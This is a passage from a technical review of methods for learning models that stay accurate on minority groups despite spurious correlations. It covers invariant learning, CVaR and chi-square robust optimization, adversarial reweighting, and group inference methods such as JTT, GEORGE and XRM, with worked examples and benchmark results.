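The other condition is label balance, meaning that every group has the same class proportions. Suppose an invariant feature $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time in each class. In a group where 90% of examples have $Y=1$, an example with $X_1=1$ has $Y=1$ with probability 96%. In a group where only 10% have $Y=1$, the probability is 25%. The feature's relation to the label appears to change between groups, so an invariant learner will penalize it.

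EIIL's groups can break this condition. On MultiNLI, Chen and colleagues found that the ratio of one class to the other was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other. A simulation in *ZIN* also illustrates the danger of forming groups from outcomes. In the worst test domain, Lin and colleagues' method reached 77.3% when it formed domains from coordinates, 58.9% when it used inputs and outcomes, and 26.0% when it used inputs alone.

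Falsity exposure can fail when there are two spurious features. Suppose that colour and a small patch in the image both predict a digit's label, that colour predicts it more strongly, and that their errors are independent. Splitting the data into majority and minority examples then puts digits whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour's relation to the label is reversed between the groups, but the patch matches the label equally often in both, so it appears invariant.

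Chen and colleagues built this dataset and proposed SCILL, a method that meets both conditions. SCILL sorts examples by the predictions of a reference model and keeps splitting them until, within each group, the predictions are roughly unrelated to the label. It then reweights the examples to balance the classes. The table shows test accuracy, using the IRM penalty for every method except ERM. The best possible model using only the invariant feature would score 75%.

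| Method | Tuned on data like the training set | Tuned on data like the test set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| True majority and minority groups | 50.7% | 63.9% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL with a purely spurious reference model | 61.1% | 70.2% |

The true majority and minority groups did hardly better than the ones EIIL inferred. So EIIL's problem here was that even a perfect split into majority and minority groups couldn't expose the patch, not that it assigned examples to the wrong group.

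Lin and colleagues' theorem still applies to SCILL. Its guarantee requires a reference model that uses only spurious features, and building one for the two-feature example requires knowing in advance which feature is spurious. For MultiNLI, Chen and colleagues supplied such knowledge by training the reference model on hand-crafted syntactic features. With tuning on data like the training set, SCILL's accuracy on a test set designed to defeat syntactic shortcuts was 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM.

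A later attempt to find minimal assumptions has a similar gap. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, study data such as molecules, where the features are parts of a graph. They require the invariant and spurious parts to differ in how strongly they predict the label in every domain, and say that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. But both processes in the counterexample meet that requirement, with rates of 75% against 80% and 90% in one, and 85% against 80% and 70% in the other. Their method also needs an assistant model that is sensitive to distribution shifts, and this model has to supply the missing information.

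### What TIVA assumes instead

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced TIVA in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*. They describe it as requiring "no environment-specific information in training data" and note that it doesn't violate the impossibility result. TIVA replaces domain labels with the assumption that some input features are independent of the label, but that splitting the data by those features reveals a change in every spurious feature's relation to the label.

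The method looks for features that don't predict the label and uses them to divide the data into domains. This split provably preserves the invariant relation between the label and its direct causes under two standard assumptions about causal graphs, the Markov and faithfulness conditions. Under faithfulness, a feature that is independent of the label can't be one of its effects. The Markov condition then implies that, once we know the label's direct causes, such a feature gives no further information about the label.

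TIVA in effect searches the inputs for a hidden domain label. The two-feature example contains none, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ both predict $Y$. If each image also carried a timestamp that differed between the domains, TIVA could use that. The timestamp would be independent of $Y$, because each domain is half $Y=0$ and half $Y=1$, and splitting by it would show which feature was unstable.

In two of TIVA's three tests on real data, the inputs included an obvious candidate for a domain label. The house-price inputs included the year of construction, and Tan and colleagues had normalized prices within each year. The land-cover inputs included latitude and longitude, and TIVA reached 68.3% on that test, against 64.8% for EIIL. The third test, predicting smiles in CelebA from images alone, is closer to having no domain information. The version of TIVA that learns its own features scored 60.3% in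 the worst test domain, compared with 50.5% for EIIL and 75.0% for IRM with domain labels. The version that selects existing features scored 45.7%, below ERM's 47.6%.

The proof covers selecting existing features, but learning new ones adds a risk. In the two-feature example, a network could compute whether $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree. They agree 67.5% of the time in each class, so agreement is independent of the label. But $X_1$ matches the label 94% of the time when the two agree and 35% of the time when they disagree. Splitting the data by agreement would make $X_1$ look spurious even when it is invariant.

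### Domains must also differ enough

The true domain labels aren't always sufficient. If $X_2$ matched the label 85% of the time in both domains, the domain labels would divide the data into two statistically identical halves, and both features would look invariant.

Even when two domains differ, they may not be enough to identify the invariant features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives an example in which $X_1$ alone and $X_1$ with $X_2$ both look invariant across two labelled domains, but only $X_1$ alone does once a third is added. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions that rule out this ambiguity. Dropping an invariant feature or adding a spurious one must make the relation between the selected features and the outcome vary across domains, and spurious features must not be able to compensate exactly for a missing invariant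 one.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, work out how the amount of difference affects the amount of data needed. They give the learner every domain label. Their measure of diversity, $\gamma$, is based on how much the average value of a spurious feature differs between domains when the invariant features are held fixed. In their main model, the variables are Gaussian and each domain changes only how the spurious features depend on the label. If that dependence is the same in every domain, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

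$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, $k$ is the number of invariant ones, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of domains. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed. The two-feature example behaves similarly: if $X_2$ matched the label 84% and 86% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, it would take about 25 times as many examples to detect the difference.

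The formula also requires the domains to vary in every spurious direction. A large $\gamma$ doesn't ensure this, since the domains might change one spurious feature a lot and leave another unchanged, as with the colour and the patch. Zhou and colleagues prove a sufficient condition that needs at least one more domain than there are spurious dimensions, but fewer domains can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

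In their simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. Random selection would also average 20%, since by default 4 of the 20 features were invariant. On coloured digits, going from no diversity to high diversity raised IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%. ERM's rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%, so most of IRM's gain probably came from an easier dataset rather than from its use of the domain labels.

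### When the answer is hard to compute

Zhou and colleagues also construct problems where the data determine the answer but finding it may take too long. Each problem has a single invariant direction, meaning one weighted combination of the features. An exhaustive search can find it from a moderate number of examples (polynomial in the size of the problem), but takes exponential time. The number of possible feature sets grows from 4,845 when choosing 4 features from 20 to about $5 \times 10^{20}$ when choosing 20 from 100.

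The construction starts from a prediction problem in which the outcome depends on a hidden combination of a few features. Each domain has fresh data from this problem, plus one spurious feature whose relation to the outcome differs between domains. The domain labels make the spurious feature easy to detect, but the learner still has to find the hidden combination. That difficulty comes from the original prediction problem and remains even when the two domains clearly differ.

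This result assumes that the original problem is hard. Specifically, Zhou and colleagues assume that exhaustive search can solve some problem of this kind from polynomially many examples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it with constant probability. They also assume that its data can be generated efficiently without knowing the hidden combination. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably recover the invariant direction in their constructed problems, even approximately.

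Zhou and colleagues motivate their premise with the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden set of fully connected points in a random network. Many researchers believe this problem is hard when the set is small enough. But Zhou and colleagues say they don't derive their premise from it, and they show that a simple version of their prediction problem is easy, because each feature's covariance with the outcome reveals the hidden combination.

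They also ran simulations in which the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. These simulations don't implement the construction in the proof, so they illustrate such a gap but don't test the premise.

The hardness result applies to the worst case, and many problems have structure that makes them easier. For instance, if each spurious feature's correlation with the label varies between domains while each invariant feature's correlation stays stable, a fast algorithm can tell them apart by comparing correlations across domains. Zhou and colleagues think coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds come close to this case, so computational hardness is unlikely to explain failures on those benchmarks. But the comparison needs domain labels, because pooled data, as in Lin and colleagues' example, gives only one correlation per feature.

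## Can training protect groups it never identifies?

Training can protect unidentified groups against changes in their proportions, as long as each group makes up at least some minimum share of the data. The method keeps the loss small on the worst possible subset of that size. This doesn't conflict with Lin and colleagues' impossibility result, because the method doesn't involve inferring who belongs to a group or which feature is invariant. But it also protects many subsets that aren't meaningful groups, such as sets of mislabelled examples, and in recent comparisons it has often improved little on ordinary training.

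### The worst fraction

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. Suppose that 90 of 100 examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other 10, from a minority group, have a loss of 1.0. The average loss is 0.19, but the CVaR for $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1.0. Now suppose a change to the model would lower the minority's loss to 0.4 and raise the loss on the other examples to 0.2. The change would make the model worse under ERM, because the average loss would rise to 0.22, but better under training that minimizes CVaR, because the mean over the worst tenth would fall to 0.4.

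We can also write CVaR as the highest weighted average loss when no example's weight may exceed $1/\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_w \mathbb{E}[w\,\ell] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[w] = 1$$

The maximum gives weight $1/\alpha$ to the worst fraction and zero to the rest. This form makes it easy to prove that CVaR bounds the average loss $R_g$ of any group whose share $\alpha_g$ is at least $\alpha$:

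1. Give each member of the group weight $1/\alpha_g$ and everyone else zero, which the constraints allow because $1/\alpha_g \le 1/\alpha$ and the weights average $\alpha_g \times 1/\alpha_g = 1$.
2. With these weights $\mathbb{E}[w\,\ell]$ equals $R_g$, and the maximum is at least as large, so $R_g \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha$.

The bound holds for all such groups at once, including overlapping groups and ones that nobody has thought of. The developer only has to supply $\alpha$. Groups smaller than $\alpha$ get no guarantee, so $\alpha = 0.1$ would not cover the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of their training set.

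Minimizing the CVaR of the error rate does no more than minimizing the average error. If a model misclassifies 5% of examples, the worst tenth contains all the errors and has an error rate of 50%, whichever group the errors fall on. Developers use a graded loss such as cross-entropy instead, but the worst examples may still be mostly the misclassified ones. In the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn that improving performance on these examples may not help the communities that are really disadvantaged.

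### The chi-square version

CVaR is one form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss under the worst distribution in some set. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a different set. Instead of capping each weight, they limited how much the weights vary overall:

$$\max_w \mathbb{E}[w\,\ell] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2] \le r, \quad w \ge 0, \quad \mathbb{E}[w] = 1$$

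$\mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2]$ is the chi-square divergence between the reweighted data and the original data. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the maximum bounds the loss of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$ if the radius is $r = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 81 when $\alpha = 0.1$. This radius is larger than necessary. Spreading all the weight evenly over one tenth of the examples gives a divergence of only $1/\alpha - 1 = 9$, whereas a radius of 81 allows all the weight to fall on as little as 1.2% of them.

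The same maximum equals

$$\min_\eta \left\{ \sqrt{1+r}\, \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} + \eta \right\}$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Examples with losses below the threshold $\eta$ therefore drop out, and the rest get weights proportional to how far they exceed it. (Hashimoto and colleagues print a larger constant, which belongs to a definition of the divergence with a factor of one half. The result is still a valid bound, but a looser one.) In practice, a developer can treat $\eta$ as a setting and train on the average of $(\ell - \eta)_+^2$.

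The bound is tightest when everyone in a group has the same loss. It is loose when a group has a low average loss but a few members with very high losses. Training may then concentrate on those members instead of on the group that does worst.

### When poorly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned about services that retrain on data from their own users. If a speech recognizer works badly for people with some accent, they may stop using it, so the next version has fewer recordings of that accent and may work even worse. They modelled the expected number of users in group $k$ as

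$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $b_k$ is the number of new users in each round and $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction of existing users who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises. Suppose that 1,000 people join each group per round and that the fraction who leave equals the error rate. A group with a steady error rate of 1% then settles at 100,000 users, and one with an error rate of 50% settles at 2,000.

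A model that starts out fair can still come to favor one group and lose users from the other. Suppose half the users want the answer −1 and half want 1, and the loss is the distance from the answer they want. The answer 0 serves both groups equally. But once one group is slightly larger, the answer that minimizes the average loss jumps to that group's preferred answer, and the other group begins to leave. Chi-square training keeps the answer close to 0 even when the smaller group has only a tenth of the users.

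One simulation began with two groups of equal size and similar accuracy. In most runs, ERM's accuracy on whichever group became the minority dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. Chi-square training kept accuracy on the minority group at about 80%.

They also tested text autocompletion with people. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English, and paid online workers to retype tweets with the models' help. In simulations based on the workers' survey answers, chi-square training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the Standard-American English group. The experiment supports the claim that the method can improve a service for a minority, but it is weaker evidence about users leaving, because the departures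 were simulated. The workers were also assigned to a dialect by the tweets they were given, regardless of the dialect they used themselves.

### Mislabelled examples

Suppose 5 of the majority examples in the same set of 100 are mislabeled, so that each has a loss of 3.0. The worst tenth now consists of those 5 and 5 of the minority examples, and its mean loss is 2.0. The other half of the minority gets no weight. The bound still holds, since the minority's loss of 1.0 is below 2.0, but training now partly fits wrong labels.

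The chi-square version does worse here because its weights increase with the loss. The mislabelled examples get two thirds of the weight with a radius of 9 and all of it with the radius of 81 from the original bound.

Hashimoto and colleagues recognized this problem and noted that classical robust statistics does the opposite by discarding examples with extreme losses. They also called their method unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the subsets it protects may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

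Real data can be noisy enough to affect CVaR and chi-square training. *Contextures* reports an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with four groups defined by race and sex. Both methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM. Removing suspected outliers greatly changed their performance, although some of the removed examples were not outliers.

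### An adversary limited to regions it can describe

With 100 examples, there are about 17 trillion subsets of 10, and CVaR guards against all of them. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, proposed guarding only against subsets that a simple function of the features and class label can pick out. They train two models in turn. The learner makes the predictions, while the adversary outputs a score $f$ between 0 and 1 for each example, which sets its weight:

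$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j, y_j)}$$

The learner minimizes the weighted loss and the adversary maximizes it. Every example keeps a weight of at least 1, so none drops out of training.

Suppose that, in the example above, the features distinguish the minority from the majority but not the mislabelled examples from the rest of the majority. The mislabelled examples raise the majority's average loss only to 0.26, well below the minority's 1.0. An adversary that can separate only these two groups will therefore give the minority more weight. If it scores minority examples 1 and all others 0, each minority example gets a weight of 11 and every other example a weight of 1.

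How much to restrict the adversary depends on the data. A more flexible adversary can isolate smaller regions, but it may learn to pick out individual outliers. A linear adversary worked best on the three small datasets that Lahoti and colleagues used.

They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table shows the lowest AUC of any protected group. They chose the settings by overall AUC without using group labels, except in the first chi-square column, which follows the tuning procedure of Hashimoto and colleagues.

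| Dataset | ERM | Chi-square, original tuning | Chi-square, tuned on overall AUC | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school) | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting beat chi-square training on every dataset, but its gains over ERM were small, and on COMPAS it did slightly worse than ERM. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that COMPAS has noisy labels, and its features also reveal less about race. A linear model given the features and class label predicted race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. (These accuracies are hard to compare because always guessing the largest racial group would also score well on some datasets.)

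The adversary's advantage over chi-square training also depended on the amount of label noise. Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped labels in the Adult dataset, with chi-square training set to protect groups making up at least 20% of the data. The two methods performed about equally until more than 20% of labels were wrong, after which chi-square training deteriorated much more. Wrong labels hurt both methods. Adversarial reweighting also can't help a group that is undetectable from the features and class labels.

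### Discarding the worst examples first

Another way to handle noise is to discard the examples with the highest losses and then apply CVaR to the rest. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends this approach to models that predict how long patients will survive.

In the running example, discarding the worst 5% removes exactly the mislabelled examples. The worst tenth of what remains is all minority, and its mean loss is 1.0, the minority's true loss. But if there were no mislabelled examples, the same rule would discard half of the minority. The worst tenth of the remaining 95 examples would then have a mean loss of only 0.57, below the minority's true loss, so the guarantee would fail. Discarding helps only if the examples with the highest losses are mostly errors, which can't be determined from the losses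 alone.

Kim and colleagues simulated two groups, with 90% and 8% of the training data, and made the remaining 2% outliers. They measured the C-index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Random guessing scores 0.5. Chi-square training fluctuated widely from step to step. The standard Cox model was steadier but reached only about 0.55 on the worse group. Discarding 5% of the data and then focusing on the worst tenth raised this to about 0.70.

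They also tested two real datasets with artificial outliers, and the results partly support the older method, chi-square training. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, it beat the standard model despite the outliers. The worst-group C-index with linear models was 0.501 for the standard model, 0.574 for chi-square training and 0.613 with discarding. On FLC, a dataset from a study of a blood protein and survival, the three scores were 0.618, 0.626 and 0.631, which are small differences compared with the variation between runs.

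Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that errors in the training data should be treated separately from later changes in the population. If an adversary corrupts a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data, their method estimates the worst-case loss on clean data with an error proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. However, the proof covers generalized linear models and Wasserstein DRO, which considers distributions reached by moving the examples a limited distance. The result therefore doesn't provide CVaR's guarantee for every group of a given size.

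### Too much pessimism

Worst-case training can also fail on clean data, because a high loss doesn't always mean a model could do better. If the outcomes in some subset are purely random, no model can predict them, but worst-case training will still give that subset more weight because its loss is high. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) addresses this by minimizing worst-case regret, the gap between a model's loss and the best achievable loss on the same distribution. When the loss is smooth and ERM has a single solution, though, this method gives nearly the same answer as ERM for small shifts.

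The size of the set of distributions also involves a trade-off. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) shows that in Wasserstein DRO, a larger radius covers more of a possible shift but adds a penalty to the guarantee. In one of its examples, any radius below 1 leads to the same decision as ERM, and so the same loss after the shift.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether pessimism helps. It adapts TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, and varies only the radius of the chi-square set. The table gives average worst-group accuracy on five datasets and on ACS Income, based on US census surveys. The second column, calculated from the paper's formula, is the smallest share of examples that could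 receive all the weight.

| Setting $\alpha$ | Smallest share | Five datasets | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average loss) | 100% | 47.3% | 65.3% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 37.8% | 59.4% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 37.2% | 59.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 37.1% | 60.1% |

No pessimistic setting beat the average loss. An excessive radius can't fully explain this, because accuracy on the five datasets had already fallen by almost 10 points when the weight had to be spread over at least 18% of the examples. There was also plenty of room for improvement, since a separate network trained using Group DRO with the true group labels reached 71.8% on the five datasets, and adapting TabPFN with inferred groups, the subject of the next section, reached 72.6%.

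Results for ordinary neural networks are less negative. On the five datasets, Kim and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 44.7% for ERM, 45.6% for CVaR and 47.8% for chi-square training, although the last two figures come from an earlier paper. On ACS Income, CVaR scored 66.4% and ERM 63.7% when training and test data came from the same state. When the data came from different states, CVaR scored 60.9% and ERM 62.6%.

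These scores cover only the groups somebody labelled, while the bound also protects groups that no benchmark tests. But a bound of 2.0 on a group whose actual loss is 1.0 gives little information about how well the model serves that group. Without group labels, a developer can't measure the actual loss either. Lahoti and colleagues list this difficulty as a limitation of all such methods, including their own.

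## How are groups inferred from a model's errors and features?

Most methods for inferring groups train an ordinary model, then group examples by the model's errors or by how it represents them internally. They use these inferred groups in place of recorded group labels, usually for reweighting, Group DRO or invariant learning. This approach worked much better than worst-case training in Kim and colleagues' experiments with TabPFN.

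Pooled data can't show which feature is spurious, so each method relies on an assumption, most often that a network learns the spurious feature first. The main methods date from 2020 to 2023, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses three of them as baselines.

### The errors of a first model

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest of these methods, known as JTT:

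1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data, and collect the training examples it misclassifies. This is the error set $E$.
2. Train a final model on all the examples, counting those in the error set $\lambda$ times:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The assumption is that, if training stops at the right time, the first model gets an example right when the spurious feature points to the correct class and wrong when it doesn't. The table shows what happens to 100 bird images when this assumption holds, when the first model overfits, and when four landbirds on land are mislabeled "waterbird".

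| Image | Number | Errors if the model relies on background | Errors if it memorizes everything | Errors if it relies on background and 4 labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 70 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Landbird on water | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Waterbird on land | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Waterbird on water | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of error set | | 6 | 0 | 10 |

A model that relies on background misclassifies exactly the six birds on unusual backgrounds. Weighting those six images ten times as heavily ($\lambda = 10$) raises the waterbirds' share of the land images from 3% to 22% and lowers their share of the water images from 86% to 38%, so the background becomes a much weaker clue to the type of bird. If the first model memorizes all 100 images, the error set is empty and the final training is the same as ERM.

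Wrong labels do more damage. The background-based model classifies the four mislabelled birds as landbirds, which is correct but counts as an error. After upweighting, they count as 40 images, twice as many as the real waterbirds on land, and the final model learns from them to classify ordinary landbirds as waterbirds. The error set is even worse if the first model recognizes the birds but hasn't memorized the wrong labels, because the set then contains only mislabelled images. The real Waterbirds dataset has some wrong labels of this kind.

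How long the first model trains also affects results in practice. When Liu and colleagues varied its training on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 passes, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 passes and lower with fewer or more.

### Why a rough error set can be enough

We can measure an error set by its recall, the share of a group that it includes, and its precision, the share of the set that belongs to the group. For waterbirds on land, Liu and colleagues found a recall of 87.5% but a precision of only 19.1%. Their figures imply an error set of about 257 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 68 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. More than half of the set is waterbirds on water, whose background matches their class. Liu and colleagues suggest that the set includes these images because waterbirds are the rarer class.

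This mixture still works because upweighting it removes most of the association between bird type and background. In the original training set, waterbirds make up 1.6% of the land images and 85% of the water images. If each image in the error set counts 100 times, the shares become 56% and 68%. Without the waterbirds on water in the error set, the shares would be 56% and 13%, which reverses the association. That may be why worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed those images. When they instead swapped every image in the error set for a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed (86%). So on Waterbirds, the mix of groups in the error set matters much more than which images from each group it contains.

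The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Liu and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

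CVaR also focuses on high-loss examples, but it picks them again at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of its chosen examples that were waterbirds on land varied between 1% and 10%. JTT's fixed error set seems to be an advantage. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50.

JTT's lead over ERM is probably smaller than it appears in the table. With more careful tuning, Idrissi and colleagues got ERM to within 1.5 points of JTT on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Their class reweighting averaged only about a point less than JTT over the same four datasets. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different training procedures, but both it and the large number of waterbirds on water in the error set indicate that some of what JTT does is class balancing.

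### A deliberately biased network

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time instead of one after the other. They make one network as biased as possible by training it with the loss

$$\frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the correct class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.7$, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example the network already gets right with 90% confidence, and 0.20 for one where the correct class has a probability of only 10%. The network therefore keeps learning from easy examples and largely ignores the rest.

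The other network is the one to deploy. It weights each example by

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the final network. An example with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 gets 0.09.

Learning from Failure assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the right one. Nam and colleagues tested how much this matters by colouring digits so that each digit almost always had the same colour. A network trained on these images to recognize the digit scored 50.3% on a balanced test set, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. A network trained to recognize the colour scored 100% in both cases, because colour is easier to learn than the digit. When 99.5% of the training digits had their usual colour, Learning from Failure raised digit accuracy from 35.3%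 to 63.4%, a little above Group DRO with true group labels (59.7%).

Nam and colleagues point out that networks also learn randomly labelled examples late. A mislabelled image with a loss of 3.0 under both networks gets a weight of 0.5, more than five times that of the easy example above.

In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) give each of a biased model's mistakes a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the model's uncertainty, so confident mistakes have little influence. This could limit the harm from wrong labels, but it would give little weight to a waterbird on land that the biased model confidently calls a landbird.

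### The least invariant split

EIIL, which did well on some coloured digits and badly on others in Lin and colleagues' tests, starts from a fixed reference model $\Phi$. It gives each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to each of two groups, then adjusts these probabilities to make the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible:

$$\max_q \sum_e \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi, q) \big\|, \qquad R^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i)}{\sum_i q_i(e)}$$

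Suppose the reference model predicts a digit's label from colour alone, and colour matches the label 85% of the time. Scaling up the model's outputs would lower the log loss on the matching digits and raise it on the others. These effects cancel over all the data, so the gradient is zero. If EIIL puts the matching digits in one group and the rest in the other, the gradients are −0.26 and 1.47. The true domains, with match rates of 80% and 90%, give gradients of only 0.09 and −0.09, so the inferred groups can be more useful to IRM.

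The guarantee in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL) assumes a reference model that uses only the spurious feature. An ordinary model trained on Waterbirds also uses the bird itself, and EIIL worked better on that dataset with a reference model that wasn't fully trained. With Group DRO as the final step, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%.

EIIL's objective doesn't always single out the useful split. One fast version of the method sorts examples into bins by the reference model's output and, within each bin, puts the two classes in different groups. If the model is confident, this can separate its correct predictions from its errors, which is the useful split. But separating all the waterbirds from all the landbirds violates invariance just as much within each bin, and it gives no information about the background.

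### Clusters of features

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look at a model's features instead of its errors. Their method is called GEORGE:

1. Train an ordinary model and record the features that its last layer receives for each example.
2. Within each class, compress these features to fewer dimensions and cluster them. An automatic measure of how well the clusters separate sets their number, and a further round of splitting looks for small clusters that the first round missed.
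3. Train a new model using Group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

GEORGE assumes that the groups that matter form separate clusters in the model's features. Sohoni and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the model would be equally accurate on two groups within a class if their features had exactly the same distribution. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ. But groups with different distributions don't necessarily form separate clusters, and a clustering algorithm may divide the class along some other line.

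GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the recorded groups reached 89.3% on CelebA. The features were the weak point on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3% when Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, a large pretrained image model. On their other datasets, BiT's features did worse than the ordinary model's, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose between them.

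### Errors on held-out halves

JTT and EIIL can fail when the first model memorizes its training data. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this by judging each example with a network that didn't train on it:

1. Divide the training set at random into two halves, and train one of two twin networks on each.
2. During training, have each twin predict the examples in the other's half. Replace an example's label with this prediction with a probability that depends on the twin's confidence. With two classes, a 90% confident prediction replaces the label 80% of the time, and a 50% confident one never does.
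3. After training, flag every example whose original label at least one twin gets wrong. Each combination of class and flag is a group.

XRM relabels examples because ordinary twins would get about half of the waterbirds on land right, which would scatter that group across both sides of the split. When one twin confidently mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, XRM changes the label to "landbird". The other twin then learns from the wrong label and relies more on the background. On Waterbirds, nearly all of the changed labels were in the two small groups. The relabelling pushes the twins to agree, and XRM does not look for disagreement between them. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins' settings by counting the changed labels, which requires no group labels.

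Group DRO averaged 78.1% worst-group accuracy on seven datasets with XRM's inferred groups, compared with 70.1% with human annotations. All of that difference comes from a coloured-digit dataset on which the human annotations didn't help Group DRO at all. On the other six, it averaged 79.5% with XRM's groups, 80.1% with human annotations and 70.3% with class labels alone, so the inferred groups were nearly as good as the human-annotated ones.

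XRM fails when the feature that is easier to learn is the one the model should rely on. Pezeshki and colleagues showed this with four more versions of the coloured digits. The table gives test accuracy. As before, Group DRO uses the groups that XRM inferred.

| Invariant feature | Shape matches label in training | Colour matches label in training | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
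| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% |

XRM helped whenever shape was invariant, even when shape was the better predictor in training, a case where EIIL fails. So XRM depends more on which feature is easier to learn, while EIIL depends more on which one predicts better. As in Lin and colleagues' example, a developer could not tell from the pooled training data whether to use XRM or ERM.

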